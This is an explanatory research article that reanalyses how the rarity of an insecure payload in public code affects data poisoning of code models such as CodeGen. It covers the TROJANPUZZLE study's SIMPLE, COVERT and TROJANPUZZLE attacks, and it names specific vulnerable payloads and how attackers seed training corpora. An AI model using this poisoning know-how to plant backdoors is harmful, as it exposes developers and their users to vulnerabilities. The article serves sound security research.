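# How the rarity of a payload in public code affects how easily it can be poisoned into a code model

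## Code models, poisoned training data and attack success

A code model is a language model that suggests code to developers, from the end of a line to a whole function. Its makers train it on source code, much of which they collect from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone may publish. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker publishes files designed to influence training, so that a model whose makers collect them will suggest code the attacker chose. The attacker usually wants the model to suggest insecure code, which runs correctly but contains a security vulnerability. Insecure lines vary in how often they appear in public code, and some are almost absent from it. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, attribute the weakness of one of their attacks to the rarity of the line they were trying to plant.

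### How a code model learns from public code

A code model works on tokens, short strings that a tokenizer cuts from text. Some words are a single token and others are split into several. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, splits the library name `yaml` into `y` and `aml`. The model gives a probability to each token that might come next in a sequence. Software completes the text by picking one of these tokens, appending it and repeating the process, as *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains. The choice is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it differs from the most likely token. The probability of a fragment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it, so a single improbable token is enough to keep the whole fragment out of most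 suggestions.

During training, the model's probabilities at each position in real code are compared with the token that actually follows. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it gives that token a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the code is safe, so when an insecure call comes next in a file, the model lowers its loss by predicting that call.

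Developers train code models in stages. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages for the open model family of that name: 825 GiB of mostly English text, then code in six programming languages, then Python alone. Each stage started from the previous stage's parameters and kept the same next-token objective. Pre-training is the long early phase on broad data, and fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set. The terms are relative. CodeGen after its six-language stage is already fine-tuned in one sense, but Aghakhani and colleagues used it as their pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, a few of them poisoned.

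Nobody reads the training data line by line. To train Codex, a relative of the model behind GitHub Copilot, Chen, Tworek and colleagues gathered 179 GB of Python from 54 million public repositories (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Their filters dropped files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. These filters would not catch an insecure call in a tidy file. Choosing popular repositories offers little assurance either. Schuster and colleagues point out that the owner of any repository in a training set can add or change files there, and that corpus builders typically choose repositories by their GitHub stars, which any user can award. At the time, about 600 stars were enough to place a repository among the top 5,000 for Python.

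This attacker is weak in other respects. They do not need to know the model's architecture and cannot change the code that a developer later submits to it. Schuster and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly and so needs access to wherever the model is trained, stored or distributed. Rarity in public code is a practical question only for data poisoning, because the planted files have to compete with whatever honest programmers wrote.

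### The parts of an attack, in one example

Suppose a developer is writing a web application with Flask, a Python library for building websites. When a visitor requests a profile page, the application inserts the visitor's name into a template, which is a page with gaps in it, and sends back the result. The developer has written everything except the line that fills the template, and asks the model to suggest it.

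Flask's function for this is `render_template`. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, it escapes inserted values by default in templates whose names end in `.html` and a few similar extensions. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes that a browser displays as plain text, such as `&amp;` for an ampersand. Flask fills its templates with a separate library, Jinja, which a developer can also call directly with `jinja2.Template(...).render(...)`. In the signature given in Jinja's *API* documentation, that class has escaping off by default. If a visitor then enters a script instead of a name, the script is inserted unchanged and can run in a browser that opens the page.

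This is cross-site scripting (XSS), listed as CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it did the year before. *Prevent XSS for Flask*, a guide from the code-scanner company Semgrep, lists the direct Jinja call as a risk and recommends `render_template` instead. However, whether a call is dangerous depends on its arguments as well as the function's name. *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly* (Willison, 2020) shows that a direct call is safe against this attack if the programmer passes `autoescape=True`, and `render_template` leaves values unescaped in a template with an unusual file extension.

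The terms of the subject attach to this example as follows.

- The *payload* is the code that the attacker wants the model to suggest: the direct Jinja call without escaping.
- The *secure alternative* is the code that a clean model would usually suggest in the same place: the call to `render_template`.
- The *trigger context* is the kind of surrounding code in which the payload is meant to appear: a Flask function about to answer a request by filling a template.
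- A *poisoned file* is a training file that the attacker has altered to teach the model the payload.
- The *poisoning rate* is the number of poisoned files divided by the number of all files in the fine-tuning set.

Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 poisoned files in a set of 80,000, a rate of 0.2%. The same 160 files in a set of 160,000 would be a rate of 0.1%. Two experiments can therefore use the same number of poisoned files at different rates, or different numbers at the same rate.

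A *trigger* is narrower than a trigger context. It is a specific word, comment or statement in the prompt (the code that the developer submits) that switches on the planted behaviour. In the targeted attacks of Schuster and colleagues, the trigger is text that identifies a company or a developer, such as a copyright line, and the model is meant to suggest the payload only where that text is present. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi proposed using "dead code" as a trigger, which is code that never runs or has no effect on what the program does. Many attacks have no trigger. The Flask example needs only the ordinary trigger context, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) mentions an attack without a trigger by Cotroneo and colleagues on models that turn written descriptions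 into code.

Terminology varies between papers. Schuster and colleagues call the payload the "bait", the secure alternative the "anti-bait", and the trigger context the "trigger".

### Counting successes

A poisoned model rarely suggests the payload every time, so researchers measure an attack's success as a rate. They compute it in two ways, which give very different numbers. One is the share of all suggestions that contain the payload. The other, attack@k, is the share of test prompts for which at least one of k suggestions contains it. Aghakhani and colleagues report attack@k for values of k up to 50. Attack@k is modeled on pass@k, which Chen and colleagues used to score Codex on programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed the tests.

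The relation between the two is short to derive. Let p be the probability that one suggestion for a given prompt contains the payload. A suggestion lacks the payload with probability 1 − p. If the suggestions are independent, all k of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Independence is a reasonable assumption here. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, for the parent measure, that it holds when each suggestion is a separate sample from the same model for the same prompt.

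| Payload probability per suggestion (p) | At least one in 10 | At least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When p is small, attack@k is roughly k times p, but as attack@k approaches 100% it can hardly rise any further. The choice of k therefore determines which differences between payloads are visible. At k = 10, payloads with probabilities of 1% and 5% differ by thirty percentage points in attack@k, while payloads at 20% and 50% look almost equally successful. At k = 50, the payloads at 20% and 50% are indistinguishable. The gap in attack@k between a rare payload and a common one is likely to change with k even if the models stay the same.

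The formula applies to one prompt at a time, because the probability of success varies between prompts. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is nearly 100%, 84% and 5% respectively, an average of 63%. Applying the formula to the average single-attempt probability, 0.36, overstates this as 99%.

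The same thing happens with payloads. Before any poisoning, Aghakhani and colleagues tested CodeGen on 40 prompts for another weakness, path traversal (CWE-22), which lets an attacker access files outside the intended folder. The insecure call turned up for one prompt (2.5%) at k = 1 and for five (12.5%) at both k = 10 and k = 50. If every prompt had shared the same 2.5% probability, the figures would have been about 22% at k = 10 and 72% at k = 50. One prompt in 40 is too little evidence to estimate p precisely, and the researchers reported the best result from three temperatures, but the lack of any increase between k = 10 and k = 50 suggests that a few prompts were likely to produce the insecure call and most were not.

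Sampling adds an error in the opposite direction. The true p for a prompt is unknown, and Chen and colleagues show that using a measured share for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a result on average. They instead draw n suggestions, count the c that succeed, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 5 of 50 suggestions contain the payload, this gives 69% for k = 10, while the simple formula gives 65%. Aghakhani and colleagues simply checked whether the payload occurred in the first k of 50 suggestions, which is unbiased for a fixed temperature but noisier.

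How often a developer sees the payload depends on the editor. Chen and colleagues note that an autocomplete tool would want to return a single completion. In that case, the share of suggestions that contain the payload is closer to the developer's actual exposure than attack@10 is. A model with an attack@10 of 40% can produce the payload in just one suggestion out of twenty. Attack@10 is a closer measure of exposure for a developer who asks repeatedly or reads through a list of options.

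### Rare payloads, rare triggers and rare contexts

A payload's *occurrence count* is the number of times it appears in a corpus before any poisoning. The question is whether poisoning succeeds less often for payloads with low counts than for those with high counts when the number of poisoned files, the way they are built, the fine-tuning set and the starting model are all the same. Aghakhani and colleagues thought so, because they found 7 occurrences of the Flask payload, compared with 87 and 504 for two payloads that were easier to plant.

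The *base rate* is how often the model suggests the payload in the trigger context before any poisoning. It need not rise with the occurrence count, because programmers may write a call often but rarely in that context. If they rarely write it in a Flask function that is about to fill a template, a model trained on their code would be unlikely to suggest it there.

Evidence on whether rare triggers work better, or whether rare contexts are easier to poison, does not show how a payload's rarity affects poisoning. An attacker can use an odd string in a comment as a rare trigger whether the payload is a call that thousands of programs contain or one that hardly any do. The rarity of the context can also vary independently of the payload's. For example, 160 poisoned files outnumber the honest files in which a Flask function fills a template if a fine-tuning set has 100 of those, but are a small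 minority if it has 10,000, and the payload may be equally scarce in both sets.

The model receives the trigger and the context as input and produces the payload as output. Training on poisoned files makes the payload more probable given the context, or given the context and the trigger together. Any one of the three can be rare while the other two are common. In the Flask case, the payload is rare but the context is very common in Python code, so a weak result could come from the scarcity of the direct Jinja call or from the abundance of unpoisoned calls to `render_template`.

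## How to measure how rare a payload is

The occurrence count measures a payload's rarity in a corpus, and the base rate measures it in a model. The count depends on what the person counting accepts as the payload, which copies they leave out and which corpus they search.

### Deciding what counts as the payload

The payload can be defined as an exact string, a pattern that allows other variable names, or any code with the same effect. Aghakhani and colleagues write the Flask payload as `jinja2.Template().render`, with empty brackets after `Template`. Working code passes a template inside those brackets, so a useful search has to allow for an argument there. Suppose a small corpus contains the five fragments below. The exact string is the first fragment, and the pattern is `jinja2.Template(`, then any arguments, then `).render(`.

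| Fragment | Exact string | Pattern | Same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jinja2.Template(source).render(name=name)` | yes | yes | yes |
| `jinja2.Template(page).render(user=user)` | no | yes | yes |
| `Template(page).render(user=user)`, after `from jinja2 import Template` | no | no | yes |
| `t = jinja2.Template(page)`, then `t.render(user=user)` | no | no | yes |
| `jinja2.Template(page, autoescape=True).render(user=user)` | no | yes | no |
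| Count | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The pattern misses two insecure fragments and includes a safe one. Dropping `jinja2.` from it would catch the third fragment, but would also catch calls to Django, another Python web framework, whose `Template` class has a `render` method but escapes by default. Counting by effect requires a program that resolves imports and follows variables. Such programs usually skip comments, but a language model also trains on comments. A workable compromise is to search with a broad pattern, read a random sample of the matches, and multiply the total by the share that are insecure. If 80 of 100 sampled matches are insecure, the estimate for 500 matches is about 400 occurrences.

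The definition used to count occurrences should also match the one used to decide whether an attack has succeeded. In their test of SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, Aghakhani and colleagues counted a suggestion as a success only if it contained one particular form of insecure query. The occurrence count should therefore include only that form. A count of all injectable queries would be much higher and would measure how common the weakness is rather than how common the payload is.

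### Occurrences, files and copies

Suppose one file contains the call twice. Thirty repositories hold identical copies of the file, and ten others each hold a different, slightly edited version. A search finds 80 occurrences in 40 files and 40 repositories, but only 11 distinct files, all derived from one original. The number of occurrences is the closest measure of what the model trains on, since every copy in the training set contributes to the loss. The number of originals better indicates how many programmers chose to write the call.

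Copying is common enough to determine how rare a payload appears to be. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 70% of files on GitHub are clones. Exact deduplication removes identical files. Near-deduplication also removes lightly edited copies, usually by estimating the Jaccard similarity of two files, which is the number of short token sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A common setting uses sequences of five tokens and treats files with a similarity of 0.7 or more as duplicates. Both methods compare whole files, so neither removes a snippet that many people have pasted into otherwise different programs.

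An estimate of what a particular model learned from should include the same duplicates its makers kept. This matters more now that some makers train on a repository's history as well as its current state. Chopra measured a random sample of 306 public repositories and found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Exact deduplication removed none of these copies, because no two versions of a file are identical, while near-deduplication reduced them to about two. The median source file had seven versions, so an insecure call that has been in such a file from the start counts once in a snapshot of the current code and seven times in the history. If the programmer has since replaced the call, it is missing from the snapshot but may still be in the training data.

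Low counts are also imprecise. If occurrences are independent, a count of 7 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 for the expected count. Pasted code makes occurrences dependent, which widens the interval.

### The payload's share of its context

A payload competes with whatever else programmers write in the same place, so the count needs a denominator. The payload's share of its context is

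payload occurrences in the trigger context ÷ all occurrences of the trigger context.

A payload might occur 500 times in a corpus but only 5 times in the trigger context, where programmers used the secure alternative 995 times, so its share of that context is 0.5%. Another payload might occur only 50 times, but 40 of those are in its own trigger context, where programmers used the secure alternative 60 times, so its share is 40%. Although the first payload occurs ten times as often in the corpus, a model that has learned both contexts well should suggest the second far more often, because its share is eighty times as large.

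The context needs a definition that does not depend on how the programmer completed it. Aghakhani and colleagues found their Flask contexts by searching for calls to `render_template`. That suited their purpose, but it cannot give the payload's share, because the search misses any file whose author only called Jinja directly. A definition based on the preceding code avoids this problem. For example, the context could be a function that Flask runs when a visitor requests a page, up to the point where it produces the HTML. Someone can then read a sample of these functions and record how each one produces the HTML.

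### Which corpora and indexes allow a direct count

Most developers of code models do not publish their training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked the 50 best-performing models on the EvalPlus code benchmark and found that only two, both versions of StarCoder2, had open training data. For the others, researchers have to estimate how rare a payload is by counting it in a sample of public code. Aghakhani and colleagues did this for CodeGen, counting payloads in 18,310 repositories and expecting the model's training data to show a similar trend.

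A payload's count in one corpus may be a poor guide to its count in another. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up 747 sentences from six novels in the training data of two open model families. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.15, where 1 would mean the sentences had the same order in both. Code corpora probably agree better, since most draw heavily on GitHub, but they differ in their dates, licence rules and quality filters. A payload that occurs 7 times in one sample could easily be absent from another.

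The largest open corpus for counting code is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a crawl of 224 million GitHub repositories in 770 languages. The full version keeps near-duplicates, labels each group of them, and lists the repositories that contain each distinct file, so a single search can count by file, repository and near-duplicate group. Users can search one language at a time with DuckDB, a database program, without downloading all 110 terabytes. The corpus excludes files under non-permissive licences and has only one snapshot of each repository. A smaller version for training, which *Fresh Data for Coding Models* puts at about 4.9 trillion tokens, has been deduplicated and filtered for quality. The full version is better for measuring rarity in public code, unless the aim is to count what a model trained on the smaller version would have learned from.

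Its predecessor, *The Stack v2*, matters because StarCoder2 was trained on it, but downloading it in bulk requires an agreement with Software Heritage, which archives the files, and the French research institute INRIA. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead used Data Portraits, an index that quickly tests whether the corpus contains a given text. The test is reliable only for queries of at least 99 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks, so they padded shorter fragments with the surrounding code. If the test doesn't find a padded fragment, the corpus lacks the fragment in those surroundings, but the fragment itself may still be common elsewhere.

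Search indexes over general training corpora give exact counts in a fraction of a second. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documents indexes of up to 4.6 trillion tokens, covering corpora that include the training data for the open OLMo 2 models and the Pile, which was used in the first stage of CodeGen's training. Anyone can therefore count the Flask payload in part of CodeGen's training data. That part contains little of the relevant data, because GitHub code made up only 7.6% of the Pile and infini-gram lists no index for the two later stages, which used only code. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more compact index, built over 46 terabytes of internet text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that takes a passage written by an OLMo model and finds exact matches in the model's training data.

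These tools can miss rare strings. infini-gram converts a query into tokens and finds only matches with the same token boundaries, so it can miss a call that the tokenizer splits differently after a bracket or a tab. Searching for two strings near each other helps count a payload in its context, but the counts become approximate when either string has more than 50,000 matches, and can then be zero for combinations that do occur. Nik Khah treats every exact count as a minimum, because an exact search misses copies with different punctuation or spacing. He also begins each batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the corpus, because a broken index also returns no matches. Precomputed tables may lack rare strings. *The COUNT* (2026) describes tables of counts for sequences of up to six tokens in all of Dolma 3, a newer open training corpus, but limits the tables' size partly by discarding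 sequences with low counts.

### Training code from outside public repositories

Even a perfect count of public repositories would leave out much of the code in recent training sets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose largest code source in the first training phase was web pages, such as tutorials and question-and-answer threads. The developers trained on these 428 billion tokens of code three times. A search of GitHub would not count an insecure call in one of those tutorials.

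Synthetic code, which other models write or rewrite, weakens the link further. The data behind *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes about 171 billion tokens of it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists code rewriting and translation between programming languages among the ways its developers produced such data. Synthetic code can shift a payload's frequency in either direction. A model that writes new Flask applications will mostly produce the call to which it assigns the highest probability, usually `render_template`, so the payload's share will be smaller than in public code. A model that rewrites existing programs may keep an insecure call but change the names around it, or translate it into another language, so the weakness remains but the exact string disappears. Where developers publish their synthetic data, the solution is to search that as well. *OctoLong* (2026), for instance, draws 1.9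 million samples from CraneCode, the synthetic code in the open training data of Olmo 3.

### Measuring rarity inside the model

The alternative to reconstructing the training data is to measure the model that came out of it. This requires a set of prompts that each end just before the line of interest. Aghakhani and colleagues made theirs by cutting real files immediately before the secure call. Because the payload's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

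log P(payload | context) = log p(t₁ | context) + log p(t₂ | context, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The following values are invented, and group several tokens in each row for brevity.

| Piece of the payload | Probability given the text before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| `jinja2` | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| `.Template(` | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| `page` | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| `).render(` | 0.8 | −0.2 |
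| Whole payload | 0.00024 | −8.3 |

Most of the payload's improbability comes from its first piece, `jinja2`, after which the rest is fairly probable. If the model gives `render_template` a probability of 0.7 at the same point, the secure alternative starts out 350 times as probable as the payload. Comparing the two token by token shows where the payload is rare, which a single corpus count cannot do. But the total applies to only one exact string. A pattern that also accepts arguments other than `page` has a higher probability, up to 0.0008 in this example.

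One can measure the base rate directly by generating suggestions and counting the fraction that match the pattern, but for rare payloads the result is often zero. If a payload has a 0.0008 probability of appearing in each suggestion, a batch of 50 has only a 4% chance of containing it. The sampling settings can make it even rarer among the suggestions. Aghakhani and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If `render_template` and a few other common continuations already reach 95%, a payload whose first token has a probability of 0.002 is never sampled, however many suggestions one generates.

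In their tests, the clean CodeGen model suggested neither the Flask payload nor an insecure call for loading YAML files (CWE-502), although the YAML call was about twelve times as common in their repositories. Both base rates were zero, but the underlying probabilities could differ by a large factor, which would be visible in the log-probabilities. To measure the model itself, one should sample at temperature 1 without a top-p limit. If 2,000 such suggestions, 50 for each of 40 prompts, contained no payloads, the average probability would be below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. To estimate what developers will see, one should use the actual editor's settings.

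The result also depends on how token probabilities are summarised. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took 16,899 pairs of a one-statement bug and its fix from Java projects, and used Data Portraits to check which of the two was in The Stack v2. Where only the bug was present, the fix scored higher on StarCoder2-7B in 78% of pairs by the probability of the least probable token, but the bug scored higher in 62% by average token probability. When they sampled completions, the models produced bugs more often than fixes, especially when the training data contained only the bug. The least probable token is therefore a poor guide to what a model will suggest. The sum of the log-probabilities is better because it corresponds to the probability of producing the whole string, and it can be checked against sampled suggestions.

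### When the count and the model disagree

A low count need not mean a low probability. The pieces of the Flask payload, `jinja2`, `Template` and `render`, are each far more common than the full call, and a model can combine them, especially if the prompt already imports `jinja2`. The prompt can also make a common payload less likely. About 98% of the files in which Aghakhani and colleagues found `render_template` import a name containing `render` from Flask, so prompts made from these files usually contain the secure alternative, `render_template`, already, which lowers the payload's probability.

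Small differences in count may also have little effect on a model. Nik Khah found that a model's loss on 10- to 16-word sentences from novels barely depended on how often they occurred in its training data, up to about 1,000 copies. All three counts that Aghakhani and colleagues reported are below that level. The threshold may not carry over to short function calls, but the result is a reason to check the model before treating 7 and 87 occurrences as different starting points. If the model's training data is open, researchers can check many strings at once. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does this for ordinary text, correlating the probabilities implied by counts of word sequences up to five words long with those the models assign.

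The probability a model assigns to the payload in the trigger context is a better measure of that model's exposure than a public count, because the poisoned files have to raise that probability. It also reflects the copies, filters, web pages and synthetic code that a public count misses. It has to be measured before the model is fine-tuned on untrusted files, since poisoning would change it. If no such version of the model is available, a count in a corpus that predates the suspected poisoning is the safer baseline. Counts are also needed to test the claim of Aghakhani and colleagues, which is about rarity in public code, because a low probability in the model could also come from a prompt that favours the secure alternative.

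## The experiment behind the claim: 7, 87 and 504 occurrences

Aghakhani and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment behind the claim about rarity. They posted the first in January 2023 and a revision with a new design in January 2024, and published the study in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer-security conference. Aghakhani's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings* (2023), still described the older design. Both versions give the same three occurrence counts and attribute the weak Flask results to rarity. Judging the claim requires both versions, because the 2024 version covers more weaknesses but mostly gives averages across them, while the 2023 version has tables of results for each weakness.

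### The corpus, the model and the attacks

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 614,901 Python files (5.88 GiB) from the 18,310 repositories. They split the files into three parts by repository, so that no project appeared in more than one. They used the first part (40%) for the test prompts and the files to be poisoned, the second (40%) for clean fine-tuning data, and the third (20%) to check whether poisoning had damaged the model's general ability.

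They mainly attacked the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, but also attacked one with 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on the 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, for up to three epochs (complete passes through the set). In the 2024 version, the 160 poisoned files came from only 10 original files, with 16 copies of each, so the model saw the payload many times but in only ten different programs.

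After each epoch, the researchers tested the model on 40 prompts per weakness, taken from files not used for poisoning. The 2024 version gives the best success rate from three temperatures, which makes every attack look slightly more successful than it would at a temperature fixed in advance.

The experiment compared three attacks. SIMPLE, taken from Schuster and colleagues, places the payload in the poisoned files as ordinary code. COVERT places it in docstrings, the text Python programmers use to document functions. TROJANPUZZLE also uses docstrings but withholds part of the payload, which the model has to take from the prompt.

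The 2024 version tested these attacks on four weaknesses.

| Weakness | Payload | Occurrence count | Base rate at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | `jinja2.Template().render()` | 7 | 0% |
| Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | `yaml.load` with `yaml.Loader` | 87 | 0% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | `send_file` | 504 | 12.5% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | one form of injectable query | not given | 2.5% |

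Deserialization turns stored data back into objects that a program can use. For YAML, a common format for settings files, the secure alternative is `yaml.safe_load`, which accepts only basic kinds of data. The payload accepts every kind, including some that let an attacker use a malicious file to run commands on the victim's computer. In the path traversal case, `send_file` and its secure alternative, `send_from_directory`, both send a file to a visitor, but only `send_from_directory` first checks that the file is in the intended folder.

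### Success rates in the 2024 version

The averages in this table cover all four weaknesses. The first two rows also average over the three epochs.

| Measure | SIMPLE | COVERT | TROJANPUZZLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack@10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| Average attack@50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| Average attack@10, third epoch only | 36.88% | 36.25% | 16.88% |
| CWE-22, highest attack@10 | 80% | 80% | 55% |
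| CWE-22, attack@10 after two epochs | 72.5% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| CWE-22, attack@10 after ten epochs | 45% | 50% | 17.5% |

Each attack was tested 480 times, using 40 prompts for each of four weaknesses at each of three epochs. The average attack@10 rates correspond to 201 successes when the payload was in code, 198 when it was in docstrings, and 98 for TROJANPUZZLE, which withholds part of the payload. The gap narrowed at k = 50, where TROJANPUZZLE succeeded about two-thirds as often as the other two attacks.

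Aghakhani and colleagues report that all three attacks were less successful with the Flask payload than with the others, and most successful with the path traversal and YAML payloads. They chart the rates for individual weaknesses but print only the CWE-22 figures given above. The averages give only a rough idea of the rest. SIMPLE averaged about 44% over the first two epochs. If its second-epoch average was close to that, its 72.5% on path traversal leaves an average of about 35% for the other three weaknesses. That average is consistent with either a complete failure on Flask or a modest shortfall.

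Whether one payload appears harder to implant than another can also depend on when training stops. The average success rates were lower at the third epoch than over all three, and when the researchers continued the path traversal runs to ten epochs, the success of every attack fell well below its second-epoch level. They had expected more epochs to strengthen the attacks, as happens in studies of image classifiers.

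### Results for each weakness in the 2023 version

The 2023 experiment used the same corpus, starting model and proportion of poisoned files, but differed in several ways that affect the comparison. It left out SQL injection, and its attacks used a trigger, such as a comment in the prompt. The poisoned set consisted of seven copies of each of 20 altered files, plus the 20 unaltered originals, so only 140 of the 160 files trained the model to produce the payload. The researchers drew ten suggestions per prompt instead of 50, and reported each temperature separately.

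The table shows how many of the 40 prompts containing the trigger produced the payload at least once, at a temperature of 0.6. Each cell gives the numbers after one, two and three epochs.

| Attack | Flask, CWE-79 (7 occurrences) | YAML, CWE-502 (87) | Path traversal, CWE-22 (504) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 7, 18, 14 | 15, 18, 18 | 22, 16, 20 |
| COVERT | 0, 3, 0 | 17, 16, 13 | 17, 12, 18 |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 0, 4, 2 | 15, 18, 20 | 7, 11, 19 |

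COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE almost always failed to implant the Flask payload. Over three epochs, COVERT succeeded in 3 of 120 tests and TROJANPUZZLE in 6, compared with 46 and 53 for the YAML payload. These differences are much too large to come from the choice of 40 prompts, so the Flask payload was harder for these two attacks to implant.

SIMPLE produced a different result. After one epoch the Flask payload was far behind, but after two it appeared for 18 prompts, as many as the YAML payload and two more than the path traversal payload. It also appeared in 112 of 400 suggestions (28%), compared with 70 for YAML (17.5%) and 74 for path traversal (18.5%). It led at temperature 0.2 as well, with 110 suggestions against 65 for each of the others, and at 1.0, with 89 against 76 for each. After the third epoch it was behind again by number of prompts, though by less than after the first.

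The payload was no longer hard to implant with SIMPLE after two epochs, so rarity in public code does not seem to have made it hard to implant in general. The results better fit a narrower claim, that the model took longer to learn the rare payload from code and hardly learned it at all from docstrings. The delay would be expected if a rare payload starts from a lower probability, and it would offer little protection to a developer who trains for a second epoch.

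The temperature also affects how large the delay looks. After one epoch of SIMPLE, the Flask payload appeared for 1 prompt at a temperature of 0.2, for 7 at 0.6 and for 11 at 1.0. The YAML payload appeared for 8, 15 and 15. The more common YAML payload seems eight times as easy to implant at the lowest temperature but less than one and a half times as easy at the highest, although the model's parameters are the same in all of these tests. Low temperatures favour the model's most probable suggestions, so a payload will seldom appear if its probability has risen but is still lower than the secure alternative's.

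The results for the other two payloads do not support a steady effect of rarity. The path traversal payload was almost six times as common as the YAML payload, but the three attacks together succeeded in 142 of 360 tests for path traversal and 150 of 360 for YAML. The corresponding total for Flask was 48. If rarity explains these results, its effect must level off somewhere between 7 and 87 occurrences. This is plausible, but Flask is the only payload rarer than that point, so the data cannot show whether its low total comes from rarity or from something else about the payload.

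Aghakhani and colleagues also tested prompts without the trigger, for which the poisoned models were not supposed to suggest the payload. After one epoch of SIMPLE at a temperature of 0.6, the path traversal payload still appeared in 89 of 400 suggestions and the YAML payload in 47. The Flask payload appeared in none, after that epoch or later ones. The planted behaviour therefore spread beyond its trigger only for the two more common payloads. This is consistent with the rare payload having a lower starting probability, since a small relative increase in the probability of an already likely payload would show up in ten suggestions, while the same relative increase for a very unlikely one would not. The two versions are also hard to compare, because the 2024 attacks had no separate trigger and relied on the trigger context for SIMPLE and COVERT.

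The models poisoned with the Flask payload learned ordinary Python about as well as the others, so a failed training run does not explain their weak results with the payload. The researchers measured each model's perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, on 10,000 ordinary Python files. Lower perplexity means better prediction. After one epoch, it was between 3.87 and 3.90 for the Flask models, 3.87 or 3.88 for the models poisoned with the path traversal payload, and 3.91 for a model fine-tuned only on clean files.

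The 2023 experiment with the 2.7-billion-parameter model can't show how rarity affects poisoning, because it used only the path traversal payload. After two epochs, the three attacks succeeded on 22, 19 and 16 of 40 prompts, compared with 16, 12 and 11 for the smaller model. This suggests that the larger model learned that payload more easily, but the experiment didn't test whether size would also narrow the gap between a common payload and a rare one.

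### The rarity explanation

In the 2024 version, Aghakhani and colleagues write of the Flask results: "We attribute this difficulty to the rarity of the target payload in this trial." The payload occurred only seven times in the repositories they collected, and they expected it to be similarly rare in CodeGen's training data. They reasoned that a model trained on few examples of the payload would need larger parameter changes before suggesting it, so the same poisoned files would have less effect.

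They measured only the first of these. The second is an assumption about data they did not search, and the third is a hypothesis about learning. They offered the explanation after seeing the results. They had not chosen the payloads to cover a range of counts, and they did not vary how often a payload occurred while keeping everything else the same.

The researchers also broadened their explanation between versions. In 2023 they used rarity to explain why COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE had almost entirely failed on Flask, and noted that SIMPLE had done much better on the same payload. In 2024 they used it to explain why all the attacks had difficulty with that payload. They plotted how far SIMPLE fell behind under the new design but did not report the numbers.

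The assumption about CodeGen's training data is important because payload frequencies in the fine-tuning set can hardly explain the gap. The clean files in that set came from the same collection in which the researchers counted the payloads, and made up about 13% of it. If the occurrences were spread evenly, the clean files contained about one Flask payload, 11 YAML payloads and 65 path traversal payloads. Under SIMPLE in the 2024 version, the 160 poisoned files each added at least one more:

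| Payload | Expected in clean files | Added by poisoned files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 1 | 160 | 161 |
| YAML | 11 | 160 | 171 |
| Path traversal | 65 | 160 | 225 |

The 72-fold difference in occurrences in the collection shrinks to 1.4-fold in the fine-tuning set, where the totals for Flask and YAML are almost equal. These are rough estimates, since occurrences cluster in particular projects. Even so, if rarity made the Flask payload harder to implant, the effect must have come mainly from what CodeGen had learned before fine-tuning. The counts are evidence about that earlier training only if the researchers' 18,310 repositories resemble the data used for it.

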